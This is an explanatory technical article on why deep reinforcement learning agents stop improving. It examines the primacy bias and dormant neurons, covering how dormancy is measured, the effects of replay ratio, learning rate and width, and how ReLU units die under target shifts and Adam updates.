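# Dormant neurons and the primacy bias as explanations of why deep reinforcement learning agents stop improving

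## What it means for a learning agent to stop improving

In deep reinforcement learning, an agent controlled by a neural network learns to choose actions by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Its score often rises and then stays flat, even though better behaviour is possible and the agent has often already collected the data it would need to learn it. Two explanations became prominent in 2022 and 2023. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) argued that the agent overfits its earliest experience, fitting a small and unrepresentative sample so closely that later learning suffers. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) found that a growing share of the network's units becomes inactive during training.

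### The learning loop

At each step, an agent observes the state s of its environment, picks an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The record of one step, (s, a, r, s′), is called a transition, and the rule the agent uses to pick actions is its policy. The agent tries to learn a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay.

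Many agents work with an action-value function, Q(s,a), which is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. With the correct Q for the best policy, an agent could act perfectly by always taking the action with the highest value. It has to estimate Q, and the usual way is temporal-difference (TD) learning. The agent doesn't wait for the episode to end. It takes the one reward it has just received and adds its own estimate of the rest:

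target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over the next actions a′

Suppose the network estimates Q(s,a) at 40, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 50. With γ = 0.99, the target is 50.5 and the TD error is 10.5, so training pushes the estimate up. Using one estimate to correct another in this way is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every step, but it also feeds the network's errors into its own training target. To slow that feedback, agents usually compute the target with a target network, which is a delayed copy of the network being trained.

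On-policy algorithms train only on data from the current policy and then discard it. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from transitions produced by other policies, including the agent's own earlier ones. They store past transitions in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it. A transition from the first minutes of training can therefore be drawn many times, and Nikishin and colleagues note that this exposes the agent to its initial samples more than to recent ones. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. With a higher ratio, the agent learns more from each step, which is useful when steps are hard to collect, but past some point performance tends to fall.

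Three algorithms recur in this literature. DQN (deep Q-network) is an off-policy method for discrete actions that trains a network to estimate Q and chooses the action with the highest value. SAC (soft actor-critic) is also off-policy but handles continuous actions, using one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate Q. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the common on-policy method and makes limited changes to the policy using freshly collected batches of data. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024, revised April 2026), reports a replay ratio of 0.25 for the original DQN, or one update for every four steps, and a ratio of 1 for SAC.

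Most experiments use one of two benchmarks. Atari is a collection of old video games in which the agent sees screen images and chooses joystick moves. Atari 100k is a version with 26 games and a small limit on the agent's experience. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the agent uses continuous control signals to make simulated bodies, including a quadruped, a humanoid and a dog, walk or run. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the best possible score is 1,000.

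### Units, gradients and moving targets

A network consists of layers of units. The most common kind, the ReLU unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, such as the squared TD error averaged over a batch. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and a gradient step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When a ReLU unit outputs zero on an input, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero on that input. A unit that outputs zero on every input therefore gets no gradient, and researchers call it dead.

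In reinforcement learning, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, the inputs and targets change while the network trains, even if the environment never does. The inputs change because the agent collects its own data, so an agent that gets past the first level of a game starts to see the second. The targets change because they include the network's own estimates, which change as it learns. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that the targets would keep changing even if the policy and inputs were frozen, because each update of the target network changes the targets for the same transitions. Researchers can therefore study changing targets separately from exploration.

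Both kinds of shift are forms of non-stationarity. Klein and colleagues think non-stationarity is the most likely reason networks lose the ability to learn, though they acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how it causes this loss.

### Loss of plasticity and the probe task

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data or to fit new targets. Definitions have varied from paper to paper, and Klein and colleagues propose one that covers most of them. Take the trained network and a freshly initialised network of the same design, give both the same new task and the same optimiser, and compare the losses at the end:

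loss of plasticity = c(O(θ_trained)) − c(O(θ_fresh))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, O for the optimiser run with whatever budget the experimenter allows, and c for the average loss on the new task. (The full definition also allows deliberate interventions on the weights, such as resets, before the optimiser runs.) A value of zero means that the earlier training has done no harm, and a positive value means that the network would have done better starting from scratch. The value is negative when pretraining helps.

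Measured plasticity depends on the task, optimiser and training budget, so the same network can look healthy when given many training steps and impaired when given few. Plasticity also differs from what the network could represent in principle. Lyle and colleagues give the example of a network with a billion parameters whose units are all saturated. Weights exist that would let it represent a rich set of functions, but gradient descent cannot reach them. Catastrophic forgetting is a drop in performance on an old task after training on a new one, whereas loss of plasticity makes the new task harder to learn.

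To apply such a definition someone has to pick the new task. Lyle and colleagues wanted one that would stand in for any future learning signal, and built this probe:

y(x) = b + sin(M f(x)), with M = 100,000

The inputs x come from the agent's replay buffer, and f is a randomly initialised network of the same architecture. Two similar inputs give slightly different values of f, but multiplying those values by 100,000 puts them at unrelated points on the sine wave. The targets therefore scatter between b − 1 and b + 1 with practically no pattern, and the network being tested must raise its prediction for one input and lower it for the next. The offset b equals that network's current mean prediction. Without it, fresh networks would have an advantage because their outputs start near zero, while trained networks' predictions have drifted away from zero as rewards came in.

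In their small test environments, Lyle and colleagues paused training every 5,000 steps, copied the weights, and trained the copy for 2,000 steps on each of ten random versions of the probe. They recorded the final loss, then resumed normal training from the saved weights. A fresh network can solve the task in 2,000 steps. In the example whose learning curves they plot, networks from later in training made slower progress but did not get stuck at a high loss. A network that "can no longer learn" may therefore still be learning, but too slowly to be useful.

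Papers that report plasticity don't all measure the same thing. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) add a random offset between −1 and 1 to each of the network's own predictions and report what fraction of the resulting loss the optimiser removes. Unlike the original probe, this keeps the starting loss roughly constant across checkpoints. But it doesn't use a fresh network for comparison, so the results can't be compared with those of Lyle and colleagues.

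Both probes test whether a network can fit targets on inputs it trains on, but not whether it generalises, meaning whether its predictions hold on new inputs. The two abilities do not always decline together. Klein and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which networks with a history of shifting data still reached high training accuracy but did worse on test images, and work on PPO in which both kinds of performance declined. Lyle and colleagues chose to measure fitting partly because many reinforcement learning problems have no clean split between training and test data. That choice matters for the primacy bias in particular, because a probe of fitting alone could miss overfitting in its ordinary sense, where loss is low on the data seen but predictions are poor elsewhere.

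### Why a score stops rising

It is hard to tell from a flat learning curve alone why an agent has stopped improving. The simplest possibility is that the agent has solved the task. On cheetah-run, a DeepMind Control task, Nikishin and colleagues found that plain SAC succeeded consistently and that their remedy for the primacy bias brought no major benefit.

An agent may also stop improving because its exploration has failed. An agent learns only about actions it tries, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, warns that an agent that always takes the action that currently looks best can get stuck with inferior behaviour. The simplest safeguard is ε-greedy selection, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε. This isn't always enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes agents that had to adjust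 a setting of a genetic algorithm while it ran. They improved at first, then stagnated or got worse with further training, which the paper attributes to standard exploration failing to get them out of a poor policy.

Value divergence can also occur, in which the critic's predicted returns grow far beyond anything the agent could obtain. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no discounted return can exceed 100, so a critic that predicts thousands is wrong and gives the actor no useful signal to learn from. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) found this divergence in SAC at 32 updates per step. It occurred at arbitrary points in training and on transitions the agent had already trained on.

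The remaining possibility is that the network has lost plasticity, meaning that training no longer improves the policy even though the data are good and the value estimates have not exploded.

One way to narrow down why an agent has stopped improving is to check whether it has ever done better than its current policy. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the average return of the learned policy with that of the best 5 per cent of trajectories the agent had generated. A large gap means that the agent found good behaviour but failed to learn it, whereas an agent with a small gap has made use of what it found and needs better data to improve further. Across the environments he tried with DQN and PPO, the best experience was two to three times as good as the learned policy. The gap was small on HalfCheetah, a simulated running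 task that current algorithms handle well. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with a reputation as an exploration problem, the policy's return stayed near zero although the agent had produced many high-value trajectories.

The gap probably overstates the failure to learn. In an environment with any randomness, the best 5 per cent of trajectories are partly due to luck, and an agent that explores with random actions scores lower than its learned policy would without them. Berseth found that in a miniature version of Breakout, DQN came close to its best 5 per cent once he switched the random actions off. He also ran fully deterministic games, where replaying the best action sequence reproduces its score, and the learned policies still fell short of that score, so some of the failure is real. But a diverged critic and a network that has lost plasticity would both produce a gap, so the measure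 can't show which is responsible.

Inspecting the replay buffer can show whether a particular agent failed to find rewards or failed to learn from them. Nikishin and colleagues did this for DrQ, a method that learns continuous control from images, on a task where a cart must swing up a pole and gets a reward only for success. The agent made no progress even though it had reached the goal in roughly 2 per cent of its trajectories, so it had found the reward but could not learn from it.

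These causes also worsen one another. An agent with a poor policy collects poor data, which makes the policy harder to repair. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PPO, the amount of random noise the policy uses to explore significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. Bordne and Biedenkapp treat value divergence as one mechanism that can cause severe loss of plasticity. When they trained SAC with noisy observations on a quadruped running task, most runs that never beat a random policy had also lost nearly all their plasticity. On walker-run, an easier task with a walking body, the noise was associated with more plasticity, and the more plastic agents scored slightly worse. The experiments covered only three tasks, with five runs per setting, but they are enough to show that high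 plasticity is not the same as a high score.

### Where the two explanations came from

The idea of restarting parts of a reinforcement learning network is about thirty years old. In *Q-Learning with Hidden-Unit Restarting* (1993), Anderson trained a network with 20 hidden units to balance a pendulum on a cart. Whenever the TD error was unusually large and no unit responded strongly to the current state, the algorithm gave new weights to the unit with the smallest output weights. The network learned to balance the pendulum in all 30 runs, after an average of 3,303 failures, compared with 28 of 30 runs and an average of 7,928 failures without restarts. His units were not ReLUs; each responded to a small region of the input space, and he explains on a Colorado State University page that gradient descent adjusts such units badly unless they start near the right place. Interest revived around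 2021, when Igl and colleagues periodically replaced an agent's whole network and trained the new one to imitate the old, and Dohare and colleagues modified gradient descent for networks that must keep learning from a changing stream of data. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues borrowed the term primacy bias from the psychology of human learning and supported the idea with priming experiments, which train an agent for very many updates on a small first batch of data. A year later, Sokar and colleagues defined dormant units by a score based on a unit's average activation relative to its layer, and proposed reinitialising such units during training.

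The two explanations are compatible, because the primacy bias concerns which data did the harm and dormancy concerns the state in which training has left the network. Heavy training on early data could make units dormant, or it could harm an agent whose units are all active. Both problems get worse as the replay ratio rises, so a remedy that works at high ratios does not by itself favour either explanation. Klein and colleagues also leave open whether dormant units cause the loss of plasticity or only appear in networks that have already lost it.

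## Counting inactive units while agents train

Most of the evidence on dormant units comes from counting them during training. Researchers run a batch of stored states through the network, record how strongly each unit responds, and count the units whose response falls below a low threshold. The count therefore depends on the threshold they choose.

### The dormancy score

Sokar and colleagues compare each unit with the rest of its layer. If aᵢ is the average absolute output of unit i over the batch, the unit's score is

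sᵢ = aᵢ / (mean of a over all units in the layer)

A unit is τ-dormant when its score is at or below τ, a threshold that the experimenter chooses.

In a layer of four units with average outputs of 2.4, 1.5, 0.08 and 0.02, the mean is 1, so each unit's score equals its average output. At τ = 0 no unit is dormant, at τ = 0.025 one is, and at τ = 0.1 two are, so the same layer can look fully active or half dormant depending on τ. Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 for their measurements, so they counted only dead units, and mostly used 0.025 or 0.1 to choose which units to reinitialise.

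*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but under its formula they average 1. The difference matters when choosing a threshold τ, because if the scores in a layer of 512 units summed to 1, more than 90 per cent of the units would count as dormant at τ = 0.025, whatever their activations.

A unit can also become dormant without changing at all, because its score is relative to the layer mean. Suppose the first unit's average output grew from 2.4 to 62.4. The layer mean would rise to 16, and the second unit, still at 1.5, would score 0.094 and count as dormant at τ = 0.1. This can't happen at τ = 0, where a unit counts as dormant only if its own average output is zero.

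A low score means that a unit has low output, not necessarily that it cannot learn. Klein and colleagues describe two kinds of impaired unit that still score well. A linearised unit is a ReLU unit whose input is positive on all the data, so it remains active but has lost its nonlinearity. A tanh unit, whose output lies between −1 and 1, can get stuck near 1 on every input, where its activation is high but it receives almost no gradient. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), a study of classifiers that must keep learning new tasks, likewise finds that the count mainly detects units with low activity.

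The opposite error is also possible. *PRIME* (2026), which trains teams of drones to provide emergency communications, points out that a dormant unit may still receive a substantial gradient, in which case training may be about to make it useful. This can happen only when the dormancy threshold is above zero, because a dead unit gets no gradient. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that activation scores are also harder to interpret in networks with normalisation layers and other activation functions.

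The count also depends on the batch of states used to measure it. Sokar and colleagues scored DQN's units on 64 states and SAC's on 256, and they found roughly the same dormant percentage with batches of 32, 64, 256 and 1,024, so batch size seems to matter little. Which states the batch contains could matter more, because a unit that responds only to a late level of a game will look dormant on any batch without that level.

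Percentages of inactive units are rarely comparable between papers because researchers count them differently. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) counts a unit as inactive if its activation is below a fixed cut-off, such as 0.00001, without comparing it with the rest of its layer. In *Plasticine*, a software benchmark for plasticity research, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) include the dormant share and the fraction of active units as separate measures, and they regard how to measure plasticity as an open question.

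### Dormant units in DQN, DrQ(ε) and SAC

Sokar and colleagues took their main measurements on DQN agents playing Atari games, with five runs per experiment and DemonAttack and Asterix as the main examples. The agents started with few dormant units, but the share rose steadily throughout training. It also rose in DrQ(ε), a version of DrQ for Atari, although the rise became apparent only as training continued. They trained this agent on the Atari 100k games for 400,000 steps, well past the benchmark's usual limit. Dormant units also accumulated in both the actor and the critic of their third agent, SAC, which they trained on four simulated bodies from the MuJoCo suite (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant).

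A rising count could mean that more and more units become dormant permanently, or that units become dormant and recover while the total grows. To find out which, Sokar and colleagues compared the dormant units in DQN's last hidden layer with those that had been dormant earlier. They used the overlap coefficient, the number of units in both sets divided by the size of the smaller set. If 40 units were dormant earlier, 100 are dormant now and 38 are in both sets, the coefficient is 0.95.

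"The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" takes the rise in the overlap coefficient during training as strong evidence that dormant units stay dormant. Some of that rise would occur by chance, however, because the expected overlap grows with the share of the layer that is dormant. If 60 per cent of a layer is dormant now, a smaller set of units picked at random from that layer would have an expected overlap of 0.6 with the dormant units.

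The pruning test is more convincing. Sokar and colleagues permanently removed every unit they found dormant while DQN was training, and the agent performed as well as one that kept those units. They got the same result with SAC, pruning every 200,000 steps. Both agents continued training after units were removed, so those units were evidently not going to recover and become useful. An unchanged score just after pruning would prove little, because removing a unit does not affect current predictions on data where it is silent.

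Pruning dormant units doesn't hurt the agent's performance. This result limits what dormancy can explain, because it doesn't show whether the agent would have done better had those units stayed active. Reinitialising dormant units in SAC brought no gain at the usual network size, and Sokar and colleagues suspect that the network had spare capacity.

### Replay ratio, learning rate and width

They next trained DQN for 10 million frames at replay ratios of 0.25 (the default), 0.5, 1 and 2. Across games, agents trained at higher ratios had more dormant units and performed worse.

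The correlation is strong, but several things changed at once. Over the same 2.5 million environment steps, an agent with a ratio of 2 makes 5 million updates and one with a ratio of 0.25 makes 625,000. Sokar and colleagues also shortened the target network's update period in proportion, from 8,000 to 1,000, so the training targets changed more often relative to the incoming data. They say it is hard to conclude from this that dormant units are the reason high ratios fail.

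A learning rate that is too large for the number of updates moves the weights too far, which explains some of the dormancy, though apparently not all of it. An agent trained with the replay ratio raised from 0.25 to 1 and the learning rate cut to a quarter made four times as many updates, each a quarter of the usual size. It had fewer dormant units and scored better across 17 games, but its share of dormant units on DemonAttack was still high.

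Sokar and colleagues also doubled and then quadrupled the width of every layer at a replay ratio of 1. The percentage of dormant units stayed about the same, so the widest network had about four times as many active units, but performance improved only slightly. This is evidence against the simplest version of the dormancy explanation, in which an agent stops improving because it runs short of working units. Larger networks may be harder to train for other reasons, which would hide some of the benefit, but a shortage of units looks unlikely to be the whole problem.

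Dormant units are also unevenly distributed through the network. According to *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), Sokar and Castro found in 2025 that dormancy is worst in the layer with the most inputs, and that condensing those inputs by pooling helps. In DQN's standard network, that layer is the first one after the image-processing layers.

### Dead units and rank in offline training

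A year before the dormancy score appeared, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, counted dead units in agents trained offline, meaning on a fixed set of recorded transitions. They compared the count with the effective rank of the last hidden layer, which is the number of directions needed to account for most of the variation in its features (here, 99 per cent of the sum of the singular values). A unit that always outputs zero contributes no direction, so

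effective rank ≤ D − η

where D is the number of units in the layer and η the number that are dead.

Sokar and colleagues report in an appendix that DQN on DemonAttack had an average effective rank of 449 after 10 million frames, in a layer of 512 units. The inequality above means that at most 63 of those units, or about 12 per cent, can have been dead on the states they used for that calculation.

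Gulcehre and colleagues saw DQN go through up to three phases. At first, the rank collapsed within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the agent learned simple behaviour. Few units were dead then, so dead units can't explain the early collapse. Next, the rank recovered and returns improved. If training continued long enough, or the learning rate was high enough, many units died and the rank fell again, often to 1. Performance usually fell with it. They believe the dead units caused this last decline.

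Higher learning rates and smaller batches both produced more dead units. High learning rates could kill units even in an agent that only learned to imitate the recorded actions, which is supervised learning with fixed targets. With TD learning, many units died at lower learning rates. Bootstrapping therefore seems to make the problem worse, but it isn't necessary for units to die.

They also tested whether they could use the counts to pick a good agent without running it in the game. They trained DQN with twelve learning rates and chose either the agent with the fewest dead units or the one with the highest effective rank. They scored each choice by its regret, which measures how far the chosen agent falls short of the best one.

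| Chosen by | Regret after 2 million updates | Regret after 20 million updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest dead units | 0.45 ± 0.11 | 0.25 ± 0.12 |
| Highest effective rank | 0.24 ± 0.12 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |

The count of dead units was a poor guide early in training and a better one after very long training, when many units had died. The standard errors are large, so the ranking of the two methods is tentative. Gulcehre and colleagues consider neither reliable unless the experimenter also controls for training length, activation function and other settings. In their experiments, rank correlated with performance when they varied only a few settings of one algorithm, but the correlation disappeared when they included more models and a wider range of settings. Correlations between dormancy and performance could disappear in the same way, and few papers have tested them over such a wide range.

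### Inactive units at the start of training

Inactive units do not always accumulate steadily as they do in DQN. Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, measured the fraction of active units in DrQ-v2, an improved version of DrQ, counting a unit as active on an input if its output was above zero. A healthy ReLU unit outputs zero on many inputs, so the fraction of inactive units is only an upper limit on the fraction that are dead.

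Ma and colleagues trained the agent with and without data augmentation, meaning small random changes to the images. Augmentation greatly improved the agent's scores but made little difference to the active fraction in the actor or in the encoder, the part of the network that processes the images. In the critic, the active fraction fell early in training, but with augmentation it recovered almost to the level of a fresh network. It later declined slowly again, with no visible harm to the agent. They call this later decline benign, because an agent with a single task has less left to learn as its value estimates improve.

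They then switched augmentation on or off partway through training. Switching it off after the critic had recovered did no harm, but switching it on late did not rescue an agent that had trained without it. Damage to the critic seems to become permanent early in training. Both the primacy bias and units that die early and stay dead would produce this pattern, so the timing alone doesn't favour either explanation.

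The replay ratio affected the early period most. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the critic's active fraction, yet the agent learned slightly faster, presumably because the benefit of the extra updates outweighed the damage. At a ratio of 4, the critic did not recover even with augmentation.

Ma and colleagues used this to build a training schedule. Training starts at a ratio of 0.5 and moves to 2 once the critic's active fraction, measured every 50,000 steps, changes by less than 0.001 between measurements. On Quadruped Run, the average return after 2 million steps was 784, compared with 579 at a constant ratio of 0.5 and 417 at a constant 2, over five runs each. On Cheetah Run and Walker Run, the gains over the better constant ratio were about 50 points, similar to the variation between runs. The comparison shows that it helps to start with a low ratio and increase it later. It is less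 clear that the count of active units was needed, because an agent that switched at a fixed time might have done as well.

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *DrM*, found almost the opposite of the pattern in DQN. They tracked dormant units in the policy network of a DrQ-v2 agent learning to make a one-legged body hop. Early in training, a large share of the units was dormant and the body barely moved. That share fell as the agent learned to crawl, stand and finally hop. The reward stayed close to zero for much of this time, so dormancy fell before the reward rose.

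In this case, a high share of dormant units was a sign that the agent had not yet learned to move, and the share fell with ordinary training. Part of the reason may be that a body lying still produces nearly identical images, so units that would respond to other postures stay inactive. Xu and colleagues leave the explanation to later work.

DrM uses the share of dormant units as a control signal. When the share is high, the agent explores with more random noise and mixes more freshly initialised weights into its network. When it is low, the agent relies more on its past successes. DrM learned in all 76 runs and solved image-based dog tasks that earlier agents of its kind could not reliably solve. Its success shows that dormancy is a useful signal for deciding when to intervene, but because DrM changes exploration, weights and value targets together, it is unclear whether reactivating the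 units was what helped.

### Larger, normalised networks

Many recent agents use networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, and residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied one such design, SimBa, at about 4.5 million and 109 million parameters. The critic's dormant share rose late in training in the larger network but not in the smaller one. Normalisation therefore doesn't prevent dormancy at every size. Network size affected dormancy here, but it did not when Sokar and colleagues widened DQN.

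The larger network also had a lower effective rank on Humanoid Run, although it had far more parameters. When Ma and colleagues randomly removed some of its weights before training, the rank rose towards its maximum of 256, and returns on tasks such as Humanoid Walk and Dog Run were up to 40 per cent higher than with the full network. They attribute the gain to several changes, including less dormancy, slower weight growth and less interference between gradients. Because these changes happened together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

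### Does a high count go with poor learning?

Sokar and colleagues tested this directly on DemonAttack. They took a DQN network that had many dormant units after training for 40 million frames at a replay ratio of 1, and trained both it and a freshly initialised network to reproduce the outputs of a well-performing agent. Over five runs, the fresh network kept improving and its number of dormant units stayed stable. The previously trained network got worse as training went on and kept gaining dormant units, even though the targets no longer changed.

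This is a clear case of lost plasticity as defined earlier, and it occurred in a network with many dormant units. But the two networks also differed in everything else that 40 million frames of training can change, such as the size of their weights and the features they had learned. Any of these differences could have made the new task harder. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly describes dormancy and similar measures as "correlative indicators" of an agent's capacity to learn.

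Counts made during training can show that dormancy and poor learning occur together, and sometimes which came first. They can't show that one causes the other, because the replay ratio, the learning rate and data augmentation all affect much more than the number of active units. Having few dormant units doesn't guarantee good learning either. *Reward Inflation* (2026) describes agents whose rewards gradually shrank or grew in scale during training. Agents had fewer dormant units the faster their rewards grew, but those with the fastest growth, 10 per cent, had the worst results.

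## How a unit becomes inactive and why it stays so

Once a ReLU unit outputs zero on all the data, gradient descent no longer changes its weights, which explains why dormant units in DQN tend to stay dormant. Why they become dormant is less settled, but the leading explanation is that a change in the training targets causes updates that are too large.

### How one step can kill a unit

A ReLU unit with inputs x, weights w and a constant b (its bias) computes z = w·x + b and outputs h = max(0, z). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L for the incoming weights is

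∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) · 1[z > 0] · x

The factor 1[z > 0] is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and it also appears in the gradient for b. If a step makes z negative on every input in the data, both gradients are zero from then on, however wrong the network's predictions are. The gradient for the unit's outgoing weights is also zero, because it is proportional to h.

Suppose a unit has a single input, which is 1 on one example and 2 on another, and its output is the prediction. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the two examples. The unit has learned w = 5 and b = 0, so it predicts 5 and 10. The targets then drop to 1 and 2, which the unit could fit exactly with w = 1 and b = 0. Its errors are now 4 and 8, so the gradient is (4·1 + 8·2)/2 = 10 for w and (4 + 8)/2 = 6 for b. What happens next depends on the learning rate:

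| Learning rate | New w | New b | z at x = 1 | z at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | −0.6 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, further steps bring the unit to its new targets, but at 0.5 it is dead after one step. It then wrongly predicts 0 on both examples, and its gradient is zero, so further steps can't correct it. A linear unit would have overshot in the same way, but its next step would have taken it back to w = 3.5 and b = −0.75.

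*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If the slope of a unit's activation function is zero on every input the network meets, gradient descent leaves the unit's incoming weights fixed, whatever the task. A tanh unit stuck near 1 comes close to this state, since at a pre-activation of 3 it passes back only about 1 per cent of the gradient. Klein and colleagues describe runs of DrQ-v2 that failed to learn and never recovered after the policy's tanh outputs saturated in this way.

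Joudaki and colleagues also find that active units can become trapped as duplicates of each other. Two units that give the same outputs and receive the same error signals get the same gradients, so they remain duplicates. A count of dormant units can miss this problem, even when a layer full of duplicates computes only a few distinct features. When Joudaki and colleagues trained image classifiers on 40 tasks in a row, accuracy fell as dead units accumulated in three architectures and duplicates accumulated in a fourth, the vision transformer. Ordinary training can separate duplicates more easily than it can revive dead units, since any small difference between duplicates can grow. In a simple network, a single step with random noise of 1 per cent of the gradient's size was enough to start separating them.

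### What can still revive a dead unit

A dead unit can recover if its inputs change. Beyond the first layer, x is the output of the layer below, which keeps learning through the units that are still active. If that output changes enough, z may become positive again on some inputs. New data can have the same effect, such as when an agent reaches a part of a game it has never seen. Of these two routes, only new data can revive a unit in the first layer.

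Layer normalisation can also help an inactive unit recover if it comes before the ReLU. It rescales every unit using the mean and spread of z across the layer, so an inactive unit still affects the others' outputs and receives some gradient through them. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, does not help if it also applies to the bias, because shrinking w and b by the same factor leaves the sign of z unchanged. An optimiser with momentum may keep moving a unit for a few steps after its gradient has vanished, but usually further in the direction that made it inactive. The pruning test by Sokar and colleagues suggests that useful recoveries are rare in DQN.

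A unit that counts as dormant only at a threshold τ above zero still gets a gradient, because z is positive on at least one input. Suppose its average output is 0.02. The unit might output 2 on one state in a hundred and zero on the rest. A random batch of 32 states, the size DQN uses, then includes at least one such state about 28 per cent of the time, and the unit learns from it normally. If the unit instead outputs 0.02 on every state, its incoming weights get a gradient from every example, because that gradient does not depend on the size of z, and only its outgoing weights learn slowly.

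### Where the damaging steps come from

With a squared loss, the gradient is proportional to the error, so a sudden rise in error makes the next updates large. In DQN this can happen whenever the agent refreshes its target network. SAC changes its target network more gradually, moving it 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current network at each step.

Gradual changes seem to be less harmful than abrupt ones. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to memorise random labels for the CIFAR-10 images, a standard set of small photographs. At intervals they gave new random labels to some of the images, from 1 per cent for some networks to 100 per cent for others. They made small changes more often than large ones, so that every network had to learn the same number of new labels in total. Changing 1 per cent of the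 labels at a time did little harm, but when 10 per cent changed at a time, the networks' ability to learn new labels declined much faster.

The size of the targets also matters, even when the targets never change. Lyle and colleagues added the same constant to a set of random numbers and trained networks to predict the results from images of handwritten digits. They then trained the networks on new random numbers. The larger the constant in the first task, the worse the networks did on the second, whether or not the new targets included the constant.

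Such constants arise naturally in value learning. In one of Lyle and colleagues' test environments, the agent sees an image and gets a reward of 1 for naming its class. With γ = 0.99, a good agent's future rewards add up to nearly 100 whatever it does now, so the value of any answer is a large constant, plus 1 if the answer is right. Lyle and colleagues found that networks represent the constant along a single direction of their features, which then becomes much larger than all the others. This kind of damage can occur without any unit dying. The DQN agent lost plasticity here even with layer normalisation, but the problem disappeared when the network predicted probabilities over a grid of possible values instead of a single number.

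Adam, the optimiser that most of these agents use, can make a sudden change worse. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of the squared gradient. With the usual settings, each step does the following:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

step = α · m / (√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the gradient is steady, m and √v are equal and the step is about α. But m adapts within tens of steps, while v takes about a thousand. Suppose the gradient has long been 0.01 and jumps to 1 when the targets change:

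| Steps after the jump | m | √v | Step, as a multiple of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.033 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.071 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.110 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.309 | 3.2 |

The updates grow to more than six times their normal size and are still three times their normal size after 100 steps. Real gradients near the end of training often change sign, which keeps m close to zero, so the updates can grow by an even larger factor.

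Lyle and colleagues (2023) trained a network with two hidden layers to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, then drew new labels and continued training. With Adam's default settings, training soon diverged and most of the ReLU units saturated. The network then failed at a task that a newly initialised network could solve perfectly. Raising ε and letting v adapt faster prevented the collapse. If m and v adapt at the same speed, m can never exceed √v, so no step can be larger than α. Lyle and colleagues also note that DQN has long used an unusually large ε, which suggests that practitioners had found part of the remedy by trial and error. Sokar and colleagues set ε to 0.00015, but at that size it makes a difference only when gradients are very small.

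### Changing targets or changing inputs

Both the inputs and the targets change as an agent trains. To find out which matters more for dormancy, Sokar and colleagues first used supervised learning, where they could change the targets while keeping the inputs fixed. They trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 passes through the data. One version kept the correct labels throughout, and the other had its labels shuffled every 20 passes. The share of dormant units fell during training with fixed labels but rose with shuffled labels, most sharply at each shuffle.

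The timing of those jumps is good evidence that the changes caused them. The network also used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so Adam's mismatched averages cannot have caused them. One weakness is that the two networks' tasks differed in difficulty as well as in how often they changed. Shuffled labels are harder to learn than correct ones because nothing in an image predicts its label.

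Sokar and colleagues trained an agent offline, so its inputs could not change as its policy did, but dormant units still accumulated. When they then replaced the usual bootstrapped targets with fixed random ones, the number of dormant units fell. Random targets are also hard to learn, so difficulty alone does not seem to produce dormancy. They conclude that changing targets are the main source of dormant units and that changing inputs are not a major factor.

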